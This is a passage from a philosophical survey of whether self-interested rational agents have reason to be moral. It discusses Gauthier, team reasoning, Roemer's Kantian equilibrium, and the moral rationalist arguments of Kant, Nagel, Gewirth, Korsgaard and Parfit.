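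In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), an essay looking back on the book, Gauthier stopped describing cooperators as maximizers under constraint. He now thought that rational people who interact should follow an agreed form of Pareto-optimizing. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal because both players could have 3 instead of 1. The outcomes in which one player exploits the other are Pareto-optimal, but the requirement of agreement rules them out, since Cinque would not agree to get 0 while Tanya gets 5.

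With this change, Gauthier no longer has to explain how an act can be rational merely because it comes from a useful disposition. But he also gives up the premise he had shared with the Foole. In 1986 he tried to show that a person who wants only to maximize her own utility should become a cooperator. The later argument starts from a different standard of rationality, and the Foole can ask why he should accept it. Gauthier can reply that people who meet this standard do better together than people who don't, but the Foole cares only about how he himself will do.

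### People with nothing to offer

All these arguments give a person reason to cooperate with people who can benefit her in return. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Hume imagined a similar case in his second *Enquiry*, in which rational creatures live among us but are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not bind us toward them.

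Under Gauthier's bargain, Ann has no reason to offer Ben a share of the well if he cannot help her dig it. The Lockean proviso does not give her a reason either, because Gauthier defends it as a condition people must meet before others will cooperate with them willingly, and Ann does not need Ben's cooperation.

Ben's parents may refuse any agreement that leaves him out, and healthy adults may want insurance against becoming disabled themselves. Gauthier also points out that generations overlap, so people who cooperate with those a little younger than themselves form a chain that extends to future generations. These arguments bring more people into the agreement, but they protect a disabled child only if somebody with bargaining power cares about the child. A child without parents or friends has no such protection, yet most people think we owe that child more help than a child who has them.

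Even when a bargain gives someone a motive to act morally, it can also be the wrong motive. If Ann refrains from poisoning her neighbor's water only because she needs his help with the harvest, the harm to him matters to her only because of what she would lose. Gauthier hopes that people who begin this way will come to value fairness for its own sake and bring up their children to feel guilty about cheating. Someone who feels this way may be a decent neighbor, but her decency goes beyond what the bargain justified, especially if she extends it to people who could never have offered her anything.

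Gauthier could answer that reason supports only the morality that is mutually advantageous, and that the rest depends on affection. This would be a substantial result, since it would cover most promises, contracts and shared projects among people of roughly equal power. But it would not cover Gyges, and MacIntosh notes that Gauthier himself seems to concede that economic man would have no reason to be fair once he had the ring and could escape all punishment.

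## The reply that people can reason as a group or by a universal rule

Gauthier's first theory, like the Foole's, starts from a person who asks what will serve her best, given what others are likely to do. Some philosophers and economists think this question causes the trouble. They argue that people can just as reasonably ask "What should we do?" or "What would I want everyone to do?", and that someone who asks either question in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate.

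### The Hi-Lo game

The case for changing the question is easiest to see in a game where the players' interests don't conflict. In Hi-Lo, Ann and Ben each choose High or Low without communicating.

| | Ben chooses High | Ben chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Standard game theory doesn't imply that Ann and Ben should both choose High, even though this seems obvious. In experimental tasks that Gold describes in *Team Reasoning*, 54 of 56 people chose High. Let p be the probability that Ben chooses High. Ann can expect 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so she should choose High if p is above one third. To estimate p, she has to predict Ben's choice, but his best choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do. If each expects the other to choose Low, both do best by choosing Low. Even if they know that they are both rational,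 they can infer only that each will do whatever is best given his or her expectations.

Ann might try to justify choosing High by treating Ben's two choices as equally likely, which makes High worth 1 to her and Low worth 1/2. Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that this fails because, if the argument were sound, Ben could follow it too and would certainly choose High, so his choices would not be equally likely. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everybody. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

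Real players may still reason as Ann did, without noticing the flaw. The 54 choices of High therefore do not prove that anyone asks "What should we do?" Gold reports that experiments designed to tell the two explanations apart have had mixed results.

Making the players kinder doesn't help either. Ann and Ben get the same payoff in every outcome, so the table stays the same if Ann also cares about Ben's payoff, or if she dislikes inequality. *Homo moralis* does better, since with a κ above 1/2 she chooses High even against someone who chooses Low.

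### How a team reasons

The question "What should we do?" has an easy answer in Hi-Lo. The best of the four combinations is for both players to choose High, so Ann should choose High. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed this idea into the theory of team reasoning. A person identifies with a group when she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. She then looks for the combination of actions that best serves that objective and does her part.

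*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) sets out the inference step by step. Ann belongs to a group. Every member identifies with the group and wants its objective served as well as possible, and one particular combination of actions serves it best. All of this is common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ann should therefore choose her part of that combination. Her conclusion does not begin with "if Ben chooses High", so she avoids the circular reasoning in which the individual reasoner gets stuck. But the inference works only when one combination is better than all the others, so two friends who would be equally happy to meet at either of two cafés cannot use it to choose one.

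Suppose Tanya and Cinque face a prisoner's dilemma as a team whose objective is the highest total payoff. With the standard numbers, the total is 6 if both stay silent, 5 if only one confesses and 2 if both do, so as a team they should stay silent. Yet each can also show that "I" do better by confessing. Gold and Sugden say the two arguments do not contradict each other because they start from incompatible assumptions about whether the agent is the individual or the pair.

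Binmore calls the claim that rational players could cooperate "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden accept his argument as it applies to a player who sees herself as a separate agent, but they reject his assumption that only individuals can be agents.

With the standard payoffs, Tanya does not need a team to cooperate. If she alone wanted the highest total, she would stay silent whatever Cinque did, because the total is 6 if both stay silent, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Gold and Sugden give a version in which wanting the highest total is not enough. Exploiting a cooperator pays 10, mutual cooperation 8, mutual defection 6 and being exploited 0. The average payoff is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. A player who separately tries to raise the average should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so she has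 to guess what the other will do. Sen's shopkeepers had the same difficulty when they acted on assurance-game preferences. Two players who reason as a team can settle on cooperation directly.

### When the other player may not be on the team

Tanya may not know whether Cinque thinks of the two of them as a team. Bacharach and Sugden give her different advice, because they disagree about how people come to identify with a group.

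Bacharach thought that people come to identify with a group without choosing to. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both would gain by cooperating tends to see a problem "for us", while one who notices that the other could double-cross her tends to see a problem "for me". Some people find it obvious that a rational player cooperates, and others find it obvious that she defects. Bacharach can say that both are reasoning correctly about the game as they see it.

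A team reasoner in his theory allows for the chance, ω, that any given player sees the game as "ours". In Gold and Sugden's version of the dilemma, suppose team reasoners plan to cooperate and everyone else defects. The average payoff the pair can expect is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)².

ω must be above 1/2 for this to be more than the 6 they would get from a plan to defect. With the standard payoffs, however, the plan to cooperate is better at any value of ω. As Gold and Colman point out, Bacharach's team reasoner could then cooperate with someone she knows will defect, because a total of 5 is better than 2, even though all 5 go to her partner.

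Sugden wants to avoid this result. He thinks people choose whether to reason as a team, and that each does her part on the understanding that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have signed. Tanya can commit to team reasoning now, but she need not act on it until she has reason to believe that Cinque has made the same commitment. She could get that assurance from a public promise or from experience. For example, people who live where strangers usually give honest directions have some reason to expect them from the next stranger.

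In later work, Sugden also requires that each member do better than she could guarantee herself alone. Tanya can guarantee herself 1 by confessing, so no team plan may leave her with 0. But he also counts any mutually beneficial convention as a solution, even if a better one is available. If Ann and Ben have a settled habit of choosing Low, they may keep it under this version, although team reasoning was attractive mainly because it picked out High.

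Bacharach's reasoner who helps someone certain to defect is hard to describe as a member of a team of two, since the other person never joined. Her conduct looks more like a one-sided concern for the pair's total payoff. Sugden's version fits ordinary ideas of fair play better, but it gives Tanya no reason to cooperate when Cinque is a stranger she knows nothing about.

### Anderson's reading of Sen

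Gold and Sugden point out that Sen's committed person still acts as an individual. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a different basis for commitment in "Unstrapping the Straitjacket of 'Preference'" (2001). She argues that which principle it is rational for a person to follow depends on who she first takes herself to be. If Tanya sees herself as an isolated individual, she has reason to maximize her own utility, but if she sees herself as a member of a group that is deciding together, she has to act on reasons that the members can share.

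Anderson's test is whether each group member would accept a consideration as a reason for everyone in the group to act. "I would go free if I alone confessed" fails, because if both robbers act on that thought, both go to prison. On this reading, commitment means acting in the way that a group member has reason to will that all members act. A worker who stays on strike to her own disadvantage need not be irrational or secretly enjoy striking. She is following a principle that makes sense for someone who regards herself as one of the strikers.

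In *Don't Explain*, the economist Kevin Quinn doubts that group agency explains commitment. He distinguishes a thin and a thick idea of it. On the thin idea, the members share an aim and the group does what is in its interest, so the apparent sacrifice is self-interest on a larger scale. On Anderson's thicker idea, members act only on reasons they could accept for everyone. But someone who can do that is already capable of commitment, so group agency cannot explain it. Quinn also sees a possible regress, because a group can act against its own interest, and we would then need a larger group to explain why. Even humanity may give up some of its welfare to save an endangered species.

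The objection to the thin idea seems too strong. Sen defined commitment by a person's relation to her own welfare, and a striker who loses her savings has given up some of her own welfare even if the union wins. Quinn's objection to the thick idea is harder to answer, though it may matter less to Anderson than to someone trying to derive commitment from something simpler. Anderson can still claim to have shown what makes commitment reasonable.

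### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer keeps each player as a separate agent but changes the question she asks. In the simplest case, she asks which action she would like everyone to take. Tanya compares only the outcomes in which she and Cinque do the same thing. She gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, so she stays silent.

For cases where people can contribute more or less, Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, defines a Kantian equilibrium as a set of contributions that no player would like everyone to change by the same factor. Suppose two neighbors maintain a shared path. Every hour that either of them works is worth 6 to each, and working h hours lowers the worker's own payoff by h². If each takes the other's hours as given, each stops at 3 hours, because working longer would lower her payoff, and each gets 6 × 6 − 9 = 27. If each instead asks whether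 she would like both to work proportionally more or less, each settles on 6 hours and gets 6 × 12 − 36 = 36. Raising or lowering both contributions by 10 percent would reduce that to 35.64. Roemer proves that such equilibria are Pareto-optimal.

Kantian players need not care about each other. As *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes, each still maximizes her own payoff, whereas a team reasoner looks for what is best for the group. A team can also give its members different roles. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a phone call is cut off. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. A team reasoner can choose to have Ann call and Ben wait, provided something singles out that combination as best. A Kantian who must choose either "call" or "wait" for both people gets no useful answer. She could choose the rule "call back if you made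 the original call", but then her answer depends on how she describes the options.

People can also disagree about what counts as everyone doing the same thing, and asking what everyone should do does not settle the question. Roemer's neighbors asked about equal proportional changes, but they could have asked about equal changes in hours. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) shows, in a model of two people with the same tastes but different endowments, that their interests can be directly opposed when they choose between such rules. A poor household may welcome a rule under which everyone gives 10 percent more to a public project, but object to one under which everyone gives another €100.

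A Kantian can also be exploited. If the Kantian works 6 hours and the other neighbor cuts back to 3, the neighbor gets 45 and the Kantian gets 18, less than the 27 each would have had if neither were a Kantian. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) reports that this weakness has led to a debate over whether Kantian reasoning is rational or has to rest on motives other than material gain.

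Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, holds that cooperators have ordinary preferences and are not irrational to optimize in this way. But the neighbor who wants only her own payoff would still rather have 45 than 36, so she needs some reason to ignore the outcomes in which she does less than her share. Trusting the other to work 6 hours does not give her one, because that is exactly when she gains by cutting back. Believing that it would be unfair to cut back does give her one, but then she has brought a moral view to the calculation. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, reports that Roemer himself recognizes that his theory is only loosely connected to Kant, who based morality on reason rather than on what anyone would like to happen.

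### Whether reason requires anyone to join

Team reasoners can answer Binmore by saying that cooperation is rational for a player who identifies with the pair. This claim is conditional, so Tanya can still ask why she should identify with Cinque. Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks reason requires her to. Both hold that a goal always belongs to some agent, so nobody can judge whether reasoning as an "I" or as a "we" better achieves a goal without first settling whose goal it is.

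The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to say which unit a person should belong to. She pointed out that a person may see that a group could achieve results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone. But if Tanya judges by her own prison sentence, she does best if Cinque identifies with the pair and she does not. If she judges by the pair's total sentence, she has already identified with the pair. She could judge by impartial moral goals, but the Foole would ask why he should adopt those. Gold and Colman conclude that an argument from purely instrumental reasoning, which takes a person's ends as given, faces obstacles that probably cannot be overcome.

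They also deny that the individual is the obvious default standpoint. Economists who study temptation often treat a person as a series of momentary selves, each with its own preferences. If the right standpoint were always that of the momentary self making the choice, a man at a party would have no reason to spare himself tomorrow's hangover unless he cared about it tonight. The rational egoist rejects that conclusion, and so he too identifies with something larger than the self that chooses. This weakens the egoist's claim to have assumed nothing, but it gives Tanya no positive reason to extend her concern to Cinque.

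Gauthier's later theory has the same gap. Gold and Colman regard his Pareto-optimizing as team reasoning and find it very close to Sugden's idea of cooperation for mutual benefit. But Sugden offers team reasoning as something people may endorse, while Gauthier says rational people who interact must reason this way. Gauthier concedes that he has not managed to connect the social morality he defends with rational choice.

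### Outsiders and bad teams

A person who gladly identifies with a group may still treat people outside it badly. When Tanya and Cinque reason as a team, their team doesn't include the customers of the bank they robbed. Companies can fix prices by reasoning as a team, or by reasoning as Roemer's Kantians do, if each company asks only what it would like all the companies to do.

One remedy is to widen the group. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed that everyone should cooperate with whoever else is willing, to produce the best consequences for all people. Anderson thinks morality requires us to identify with a community that includes all our narrower groups. She calls this community the Kingdom of Ends, after Kant, and admits she has no argument that reason requires us to identify with it. Sugden's version, by contrast, requires plans in which each member's participation helps to produce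 the gain, so a person who can contribute nothing is as unprotected as under Gauthier's bargain.

A team can also wrong its own members. If its objective is the highest total, it prefers a plan that gives Ann 12 and Ben nothing to one that gives them 5 each, and Ben is supposed to go along with it. Bacharach expected people who know nothing about one another to include some fairness in the team's objective, though he offered this as a hypothesis to test. Sugden rules out the plan if Ben could guarantee himself more than nothing on his own.

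Most people also belong to several groups at once. A striker may be a mother whose children need her wages. The best plan for the union may not be the best plan for her family. Gold finds little or no research on how a person should decide which group to reason as part of. Gyges belonged to the king's court when he conspired with the queen. He could have asked "What should we do?" as a member of the court or as one of two conspirators, and team reasoning gives him no way to choose between them.

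## The view that immoral action is contrary to reason

Team reasoning gives Gyges no reason to count the king as a member of his team, but moral rationalists say he does not need one. They think reason requires whatever morality requires, so Gyges reasons badly when he kills the king, whatever he wants and whichever group he identifies with. This view is stronger than the claim that it is always rational to do the right thing. The weaker claim allows that a clerk who embezzles and a clerk who leaves the money alone are both rational, but a moral rationalist thinks the embezzler is not.

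The philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that most of us will one day find that morality requires something hard of us, such as taking on a grave responsibility for which we feel inadequate. Someone in that position may want to know why morality has authority over her. Moral rationalists answer that she already accepts this authority whenever she reasons about what to do.

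### Kant's argument and the consistent egoist

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this view in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Some requirements apply to us only because of our aims, as when a person who wants to catch a train ought to leave now. Kant called these hypothetical imperatives. He thought that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply whatever we want, and so must follow from what it is to be a rational being. He concluded that we should act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that we can will as universal laws.

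One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not borrow by making one. Kant argues, roughly, that a rational person acts on principles that would justify the same conduct in anyone else in his position, so he must be able to will that everyone act on them. The borrower cannot consistently will this, because his plan works only if most other people do not follow it. His act is therefore contrary to reason. Kant is not predicting that others will copy the borrower, nor is he asking which common practice would benefit the borrower most, as Roemer's cooperators ask about themselves.

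The result of the test depends on how we describe the maxim. Suppose Gyges acts on the maxim "If I find a ring that makes me invisible, I will use it to take a throne." His plan would still work if everyone with such a ring did the same, since hardly anyone would find one. Kantians reply that the maxim must state the principle he really acts on, which is closer to "I will kill anyone who stands between me and what I want." A man who willed this for everyone would also be willing that he be murdered whenever he was in someone's way. This answer is plausible, but it requires a way of identifying a person's real principle that does not already assume which acts are wrong.

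Kant has another argument that does not depend on the wording of a maxim. Each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, something that matters for its own sake. Every other rational being regards his own existence this way too, on the same rational ground. Kant concludes that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, divides this reasoning into two stages, in which Kant first establishes what a person must accept about himself and then extends it to everyone else.

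A consistent egoist agrees that she has reason to serve her own interests and that you have just as much reason to serve yours, but she denies that either of you has any reason to serve the other's. She applies the same principle to everyone, so she is not making an exception of herself. In a chess game, I can see that my opponent has an excellent reason to attack my king without thinking that I have any reason to help him. Thomas Nagel, Alan Gewirth and Korsgaard each try to show that nobody can think about her whole life in this way.

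### Nagel's argument from prudence

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel began with a claim most egoists accept, that we have reason to prepare for our own future. Suppose Clara will move to Rome next year and will need to speak Italian there. She has a reason to start lessons now, even if she has no desire to study today. Nagel explained this reason by her view of herself as a person who exists at many times, all equally real. If she denied that next year's needs gave her any reason now, she would fail to see her future as fully her own.

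Nagel then argued that Clara must also think of herself as one person among others who are equally real. When she is in pain, she can think "I am in pain" or, impersonally, "someone is in pain", and she should be able to reach the same practical conclusions either way. If her pain gives her a reason to act only because it is hers, that reason disappears when she describes the situation impersonally. Nagel concluded that she must be able to state her reasons without referring to herself, and such reasons apply to other people's pain as well. He argued that if she rejects this, she falls into a kind of solipsism, in which other people are not fully real to her when she decides what to do.

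*Nagel's Internalism* describes the altruism Nagel defends as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's action. This altruism differs from what Sen calls sympathy because Clara can have a reason to help even if she has no distress of her own to relieve.

The consistent egoist can reply that she, too, can describe herself impersonally. She can say that Clara has reason to relieve Clara's pain and David has reason to relieve David's, without mentioning which of them she is. She fully believes that David's pain is real and dreadful for him. Nicholas Sturgeon criticized Nagel's argument in detail in 1974, and Nagel abandoned it. In *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, Powell concludes that any argument of this kind must fail.

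Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to revive this view. He asks us to imagine an impersonal being that knows every fact about the world, including exactly what it feels like to be each person. If this being controlled what everyone did, it would have no reason to make person A favor A's interests over B's. Now suppose the being finds itself in A's mind. Thomas argues that its apparent discovery, "I am A," could give it no new reason to favor A, because it already knew that A has the experience of being A.

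Even if Thomas is right that the being learns nothing new when it becomes A, the egoist can reply that it already knew that A has a reason to favor A. The being did not have this reason before because it was not A. Once it is A, the reason applies to it, though it has discovered nothing. The thought experiment shows that egoism would make little sense for a being that is nobody in particular, which the egoist never denied.

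Sidgwick met the same obstacle in the nineteenth century. Paytas (2015) explains in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally* that Sidgwick thought no one's good matters more than anyone else's "from the point of view of the universe", and that a rational being should aim at good generally. It seems to follow that we should care about everyone's good equally. But an egoist can accept both principles if she thinks that "good" always means good for some particular person, so that the only good Clara has reason to aim at is her own. Paytas defends Sidgwick's derivation by arguing that everyone has reason to promote each person's good. He acknowledges that some philosophers who agree with this still think a person's own good may count for more in her decisions.

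### Gewirth's argument from the needs of an agent

Gewirth tried to reach morality without assuming anything about good from an impersonal standpoint. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he started from the fact that a person acts for purposes, whatever they are. Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, sets out the reasoning of a representative agent called Albert:

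1. Albert acts voluntarily for some purpose, so he values that purpose enough to pursue it.
2. He ought to do whatever is necessary to achieve the purpose, or else give it up.
3. Whatever his purposes are, he needs certain things in order to act successfully, such as life, health, freedom and accurate information. He ought therefore to defend them, unless he is willing to let his ability to act suffer.
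4. He cannot keep these things if other people take them away. He must therefore hold that others ought not to do so against his will, which amounts to claiming a right.
5. He must claim this right simply because he is an agent. If he claimed it because his name is Albert, he would imply that he would lose the right by changing his name, though he would still need everything it protects.
6. Brenda is an agent too, so Albert must accept that she has the same right.

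Gewirth concluded that anyone who denies these rights to others contradicts the claim that he is an agent himself. He inferred that we should respect the rights of all agents to what they need in order to act, and called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. It also requires people to help, when they can, anyone who cannot meet these needs alone. Otherwise, it leaves Albert free to live as he likes.

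The philosopher Bernard Williams, who constructed a similar argument in order to criticize it, objected to the fourth step. Albert's need for freedom gives him a reason to resist Brenda if she tries to lock him up, but it does not follow that she has any reason to leave him alone. He can fight her without saying that she violates his rights, and can decline to make claims about rights at all. Williams added that if wanting something badly were enough to support such a claim, Albert would have to claim a right to achieve every one of his purposes. Korsgaard likewise argues that consistency forces me to admit that your desires give you reasons, but does not force me to share those reasons.

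Beyleveld thinks this objection defeats the argument Williams constructed but not Gewirth's. Williams's Albert defends his freedom because it helps him get what he wants. Gewirth's Albert must defend it because he would otherwise fail to understand what it is to be an agent. His claim therefore rests on something he shares with Brenda, not on his particular desires.

The egoist can still accept the general principle that all agents ought to defend their own ability to act. This principle implies that Brenda ought to defend hers, but not that Albert ought to respect it. Beyleveld argues that Albert must accept that Brenda has this authority over her own life, or else deny that he himself is an agent. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must treat his own agency as the source of her authority, and so respect that authority. This inference seems doubtful because it moves from what Albert must believe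 to why that belief is true. To think of himself as an agent, Albert must also believe that he exists, but his agency is not the reason he exists.

Gewirth's argument works better for people who are already impartial than for the consistent egoist, who has not committed to treating other people's needs as equal to his own. Beyleveld shows that if Albert must defend his own basic needs, and gives Brenda's needs the same weight, he has to grant her the same protection. Governments that have endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights have accepted something like this equality, so the argument may help to settle which rights they must protect.

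### Korsgaard's argument from identity

Korsgaard starts from the fact that human beings can step back from their desires. A dog that wants to chase a rabbit chases it, but a person can ask whether she should act on what she wants. To answer, she needs reasons, and Korsgaard thinks she gets them from a practical identity, a description of herself under which she values her life. A mother has reasons to feed her child, and a philosopher has reasons to answer an objection. But a person can question any of these roles. According to Korsgaard, the roles can give her reasons only because she is a human being who needs some practical identity to act. If she treats those reasons as genuine, she must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose and act for reasons.

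Valuing what one chooses may not commit one to valuing oneself. A sick man values a medicine only because he is ill, but he does not value his illness. Likewise, an egoist could think that things matter to her because of her humanity without thinking that her humanity itself has value. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard proposes that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we treat it as good absolutely, and so express the value we place on ourselves. But an egoist who thinks only that her happiness is good for her will deny that she treats it as good absolutely. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) revisits this part of the argument in light of work by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton, and traces Korsgaard's position to Kant's view that freedom has objective value.

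Korsgaard tries to get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's by arguing that reasons are public. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could in principle understand, and Korsgaard thinks that reasons, similarly, must be capable of being shared. She imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You would resent it as well as dislike it, and think the other person had an obligation to stop. If your humanity is what obliges others to stop, then the stranger's humanity obliges you to stop too.

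This example is persuasive because most of us would feel the resentment. But the consistent egoist might only dislike the pain and wish it would end. She understands the stranger's words and knows why he wants her to stop, just as a chess player understands his opponent's plan, but being able to share his reason doesn't mean she is bound by it. Beyleveld also points out that Wittgenstein's argument is relevant at best to whether we must recognize the stranger as a person, and that we could do so and still ask why we owe him anything.

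De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, agrees with critics of the argument from public reasons but finds another argument in Korsgaard's earlier and later writings. This argument resembles Gewirth's claim that being an agent is enough to support the value a person places on herself, so it may face the same question about why one agent's value should give reasons to another. *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* suggests a different way to connect one agent's value to another's reasons, drawing on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who favors nobody. It argues that we use this shared standpoint to determine how much at least some of our own reasons weigh. The egoist would have to show that she can weigh her reasons without it, perhaps by asking only how much each option would benefit her.

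Korsgaard's theory also has to explain how people can act badly. She thinks the principles of morality make someone a unified agent, so a person who violates them fails to unify herself. Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, raises the case of a gangster whose identity gives him plenty of reasons and who acts on them effectively. If moral principles make a will, it is hard to see how his crimes can come from his will. Korsgaard can answer that agency comes in degrees and that the gangster is a defective agent. Pauer-Studer replies that acting badly already requires a unified agent, and that when we condemn a crime we do not usually mean that the criminal lacks unity.

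David Enoch raises a more general objection to such arguments. Even if being an agent commits us to morality, someone might ask why he should be an agent rather than something slightly different that carries no such commitment. A defender can reply that anyone who asks for a reason is already an agent and so cannot opt out. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, defends Gewirth's method against Enoch's criticism. Such a reply helps against someone who wants to stop being an agent, but the consistent egoist is content to be one and denies only that this commits her to morality.

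### What the egoist has to assume

The egoist can reject each argument by asking why other people's interests should matter to her. But rational egoism is also a claim about what reason requires, and it needs a defense. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that it does not follow, as some people think, from the principle that we should take the means to our ends, because this principle does not specify what our ends should be. The egoist thinks we should aim at our own greatest overall satisfaction, even when we would prefer to satisfy a particular desire at its expense.

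An egoist could reply that people really want only what makes them happy, and that other desires rest on mistakes. Korsgaard compares a man who drinks vinegar because he thinks it is vodka with an addict who takes heroin. The first man does not want vinegar, and will put down the glass when he learns what is in it. The addict may know exactly what heroin is doing to him and want it anyway. If people always wanted whatever they believed would make them happiest, nobody could knowingly violate the egoist's principle. The principle would then describe how people behave, and could not serve as a standard for how they ought to.

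Korsgaard concludes that the egoist has to defend a view about what is good, and so loses the apparent advantage of relying only on ordinary desires and efficient means. The rational egoist is then in a similar position to the moral rationalist, since each holds that reason favors some aims over others. Korsgaard does not conclude that egoism is incoherent.

### Parfit on egoism in groups

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit further challenges rational egoism, which he calls the self-interest theory. He begins by rejecting the argument that the theory fails by its own standard and that self-interest itself favors morality. The argument relies on prisoner's dilemmas, such as the one fishermen face when they share a lake with declining stocks and must decide whether to restrict their catches. If everyone follows the self-interest theory, each does worse than if nobody had. Parfit calls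 a theory with this result "directly collectively self-defeating".

Parfit answers that the self-interest theory gives each person the aim of making his own life go as well as possible. A fisherman who restricts his catch does worse by that standard than he could have, even if the group does better when everyone restricts theirs. The theory applies to everyone, but it is not a code for people to adopt together. If egoists were choosing a code to teach in schools, they would choose some version of morality, but it still wouldn't be irrational, by egoistic standards, for one of them to break it when it suited him.

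Ordinary morality can be self-defeating in the same way. Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either her own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm. So if collective failure alone refuted a theory, it would refute the ordinary view that parents should put their own children first. Parfit proposes revising that view so that in such cases all the parents should ideally do what is best for all their children. An egoist has no similar reason to revise her theory, since she never offered it as a guide for groups.

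### Parfit's attack from two sides

Parfit then argues that the self-interest theory is wrong about individuals. He imagines choosing to die painfully to save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly and wants above all to save them. If he let them die, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The self-interest theory implies that his sacrifice is irrational, but Parfit asks why we should believe this when his concern for the others seems no less rational than concern for himself. He says the same of an artist who cares more about producing a masterpiece than about her own welfare. He admits that this is not a proof. But the egoist needs to show that self-interest is the only aim it is rational to put first, and the examples make that hard to believe.

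His more systematic argument compares egoism with two rivals. On the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do what best achieves the aims she has now. On an impartial theory, she has equal reason to promote anyone's good.

| Theory | Can reasons depend on who you are? | Can reasons depend on what time it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
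| Impartial theory | No | No |

The egoist gives equal weight to all times in her own life, but not to all persons. If an altruist asks her to help a stranger, she replies, "Why should I give weight to aims that are not mine?" But a smoker who does not care about his old age can ask her, "Why should I give weight now to aims that are not mine now?" She might answer that a painful illness will be just as bad in thirty years as it would be today. Chappell notes in *Parfit's Ethics* that the altruist can give the same answer to her, because pain also feels just as bad when somebody else has it. If she says instead that each person may give special weight to her own point of view, the smoker can say the same about his present point of view.

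The present-aim theory takes into account people's present concern for their future, though it may sound absurd if we take it to mean that only present welfare matters. Parfit describes a man in agony who can either endure it for one more minute and then be free of it forever, or press a button that stops it at once but brings it back within minutes for fifty years. Someone who cared only about how he felt at that moment would press the button. The theory does not advise most people to press it, because they now care about their future. Parfit prefers a critical version of the theory, which counts some aims as irrational and can require people to care about their whole lives, though it need not require them to care about their own lives more than about anything else.

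Adams (1989) objects that an egoist does not need a special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit treats pain as rationally important but not the smell of eucalyptus, and he relies on this difference being obvious rather than arguing for it. An egoist may find it equally obvious that her own future matters to her in a way that a stranger's does not. She can also appeal, as Sidgwick did, to the idea that the distinction between persons is real and fundamental, whereas the moments of a life all belong to the same person. Parfit rejects this picture of personal identity later in the book, so this part of the dispute depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

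Adams's reply weakens the charge of inconsistency, but it does not explain why Parfit's heroic death would be irrational. Chappell reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject rational egoism, partly because of Parfit's arguments.

Rejecting egoism does not establish moral rationalism, however. Rabinowicz (2016) describes Parfit as choosing complete neutrality between persons and times, but *Parfit's P* quotes his conclusion that we should accept the critical present-aim theory. On that theory, dying for others can be rational even when refusing would not be irrational. Parfit considers adding a requirement that everyone care most about morality, which would make it irrational to do what one believes is wrong. But his case against egoism does not depend on this requirement, and he does not show that everyone must accept it.

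De Kenessey, in *The Relation between Moral Reasons and Moral Requirement*, defends moral rationalism differently. On his account, morality requires an act only when the moral reasons for it are enough on their own to outweigh all the reasons, moral or not, for doing anything else. We therefore always have most reason to do what morality requires. But the account also implies that if Gyges's reasons for taking the throne outweighed the moral reasons against killing the king, the killing would not have been wrong. Most people are surer that it was wrong than of how those reasons compare, so the account preserves moral rationalism but gives us no way to convince Gyges.

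### Why Sen is not a moral rationalist

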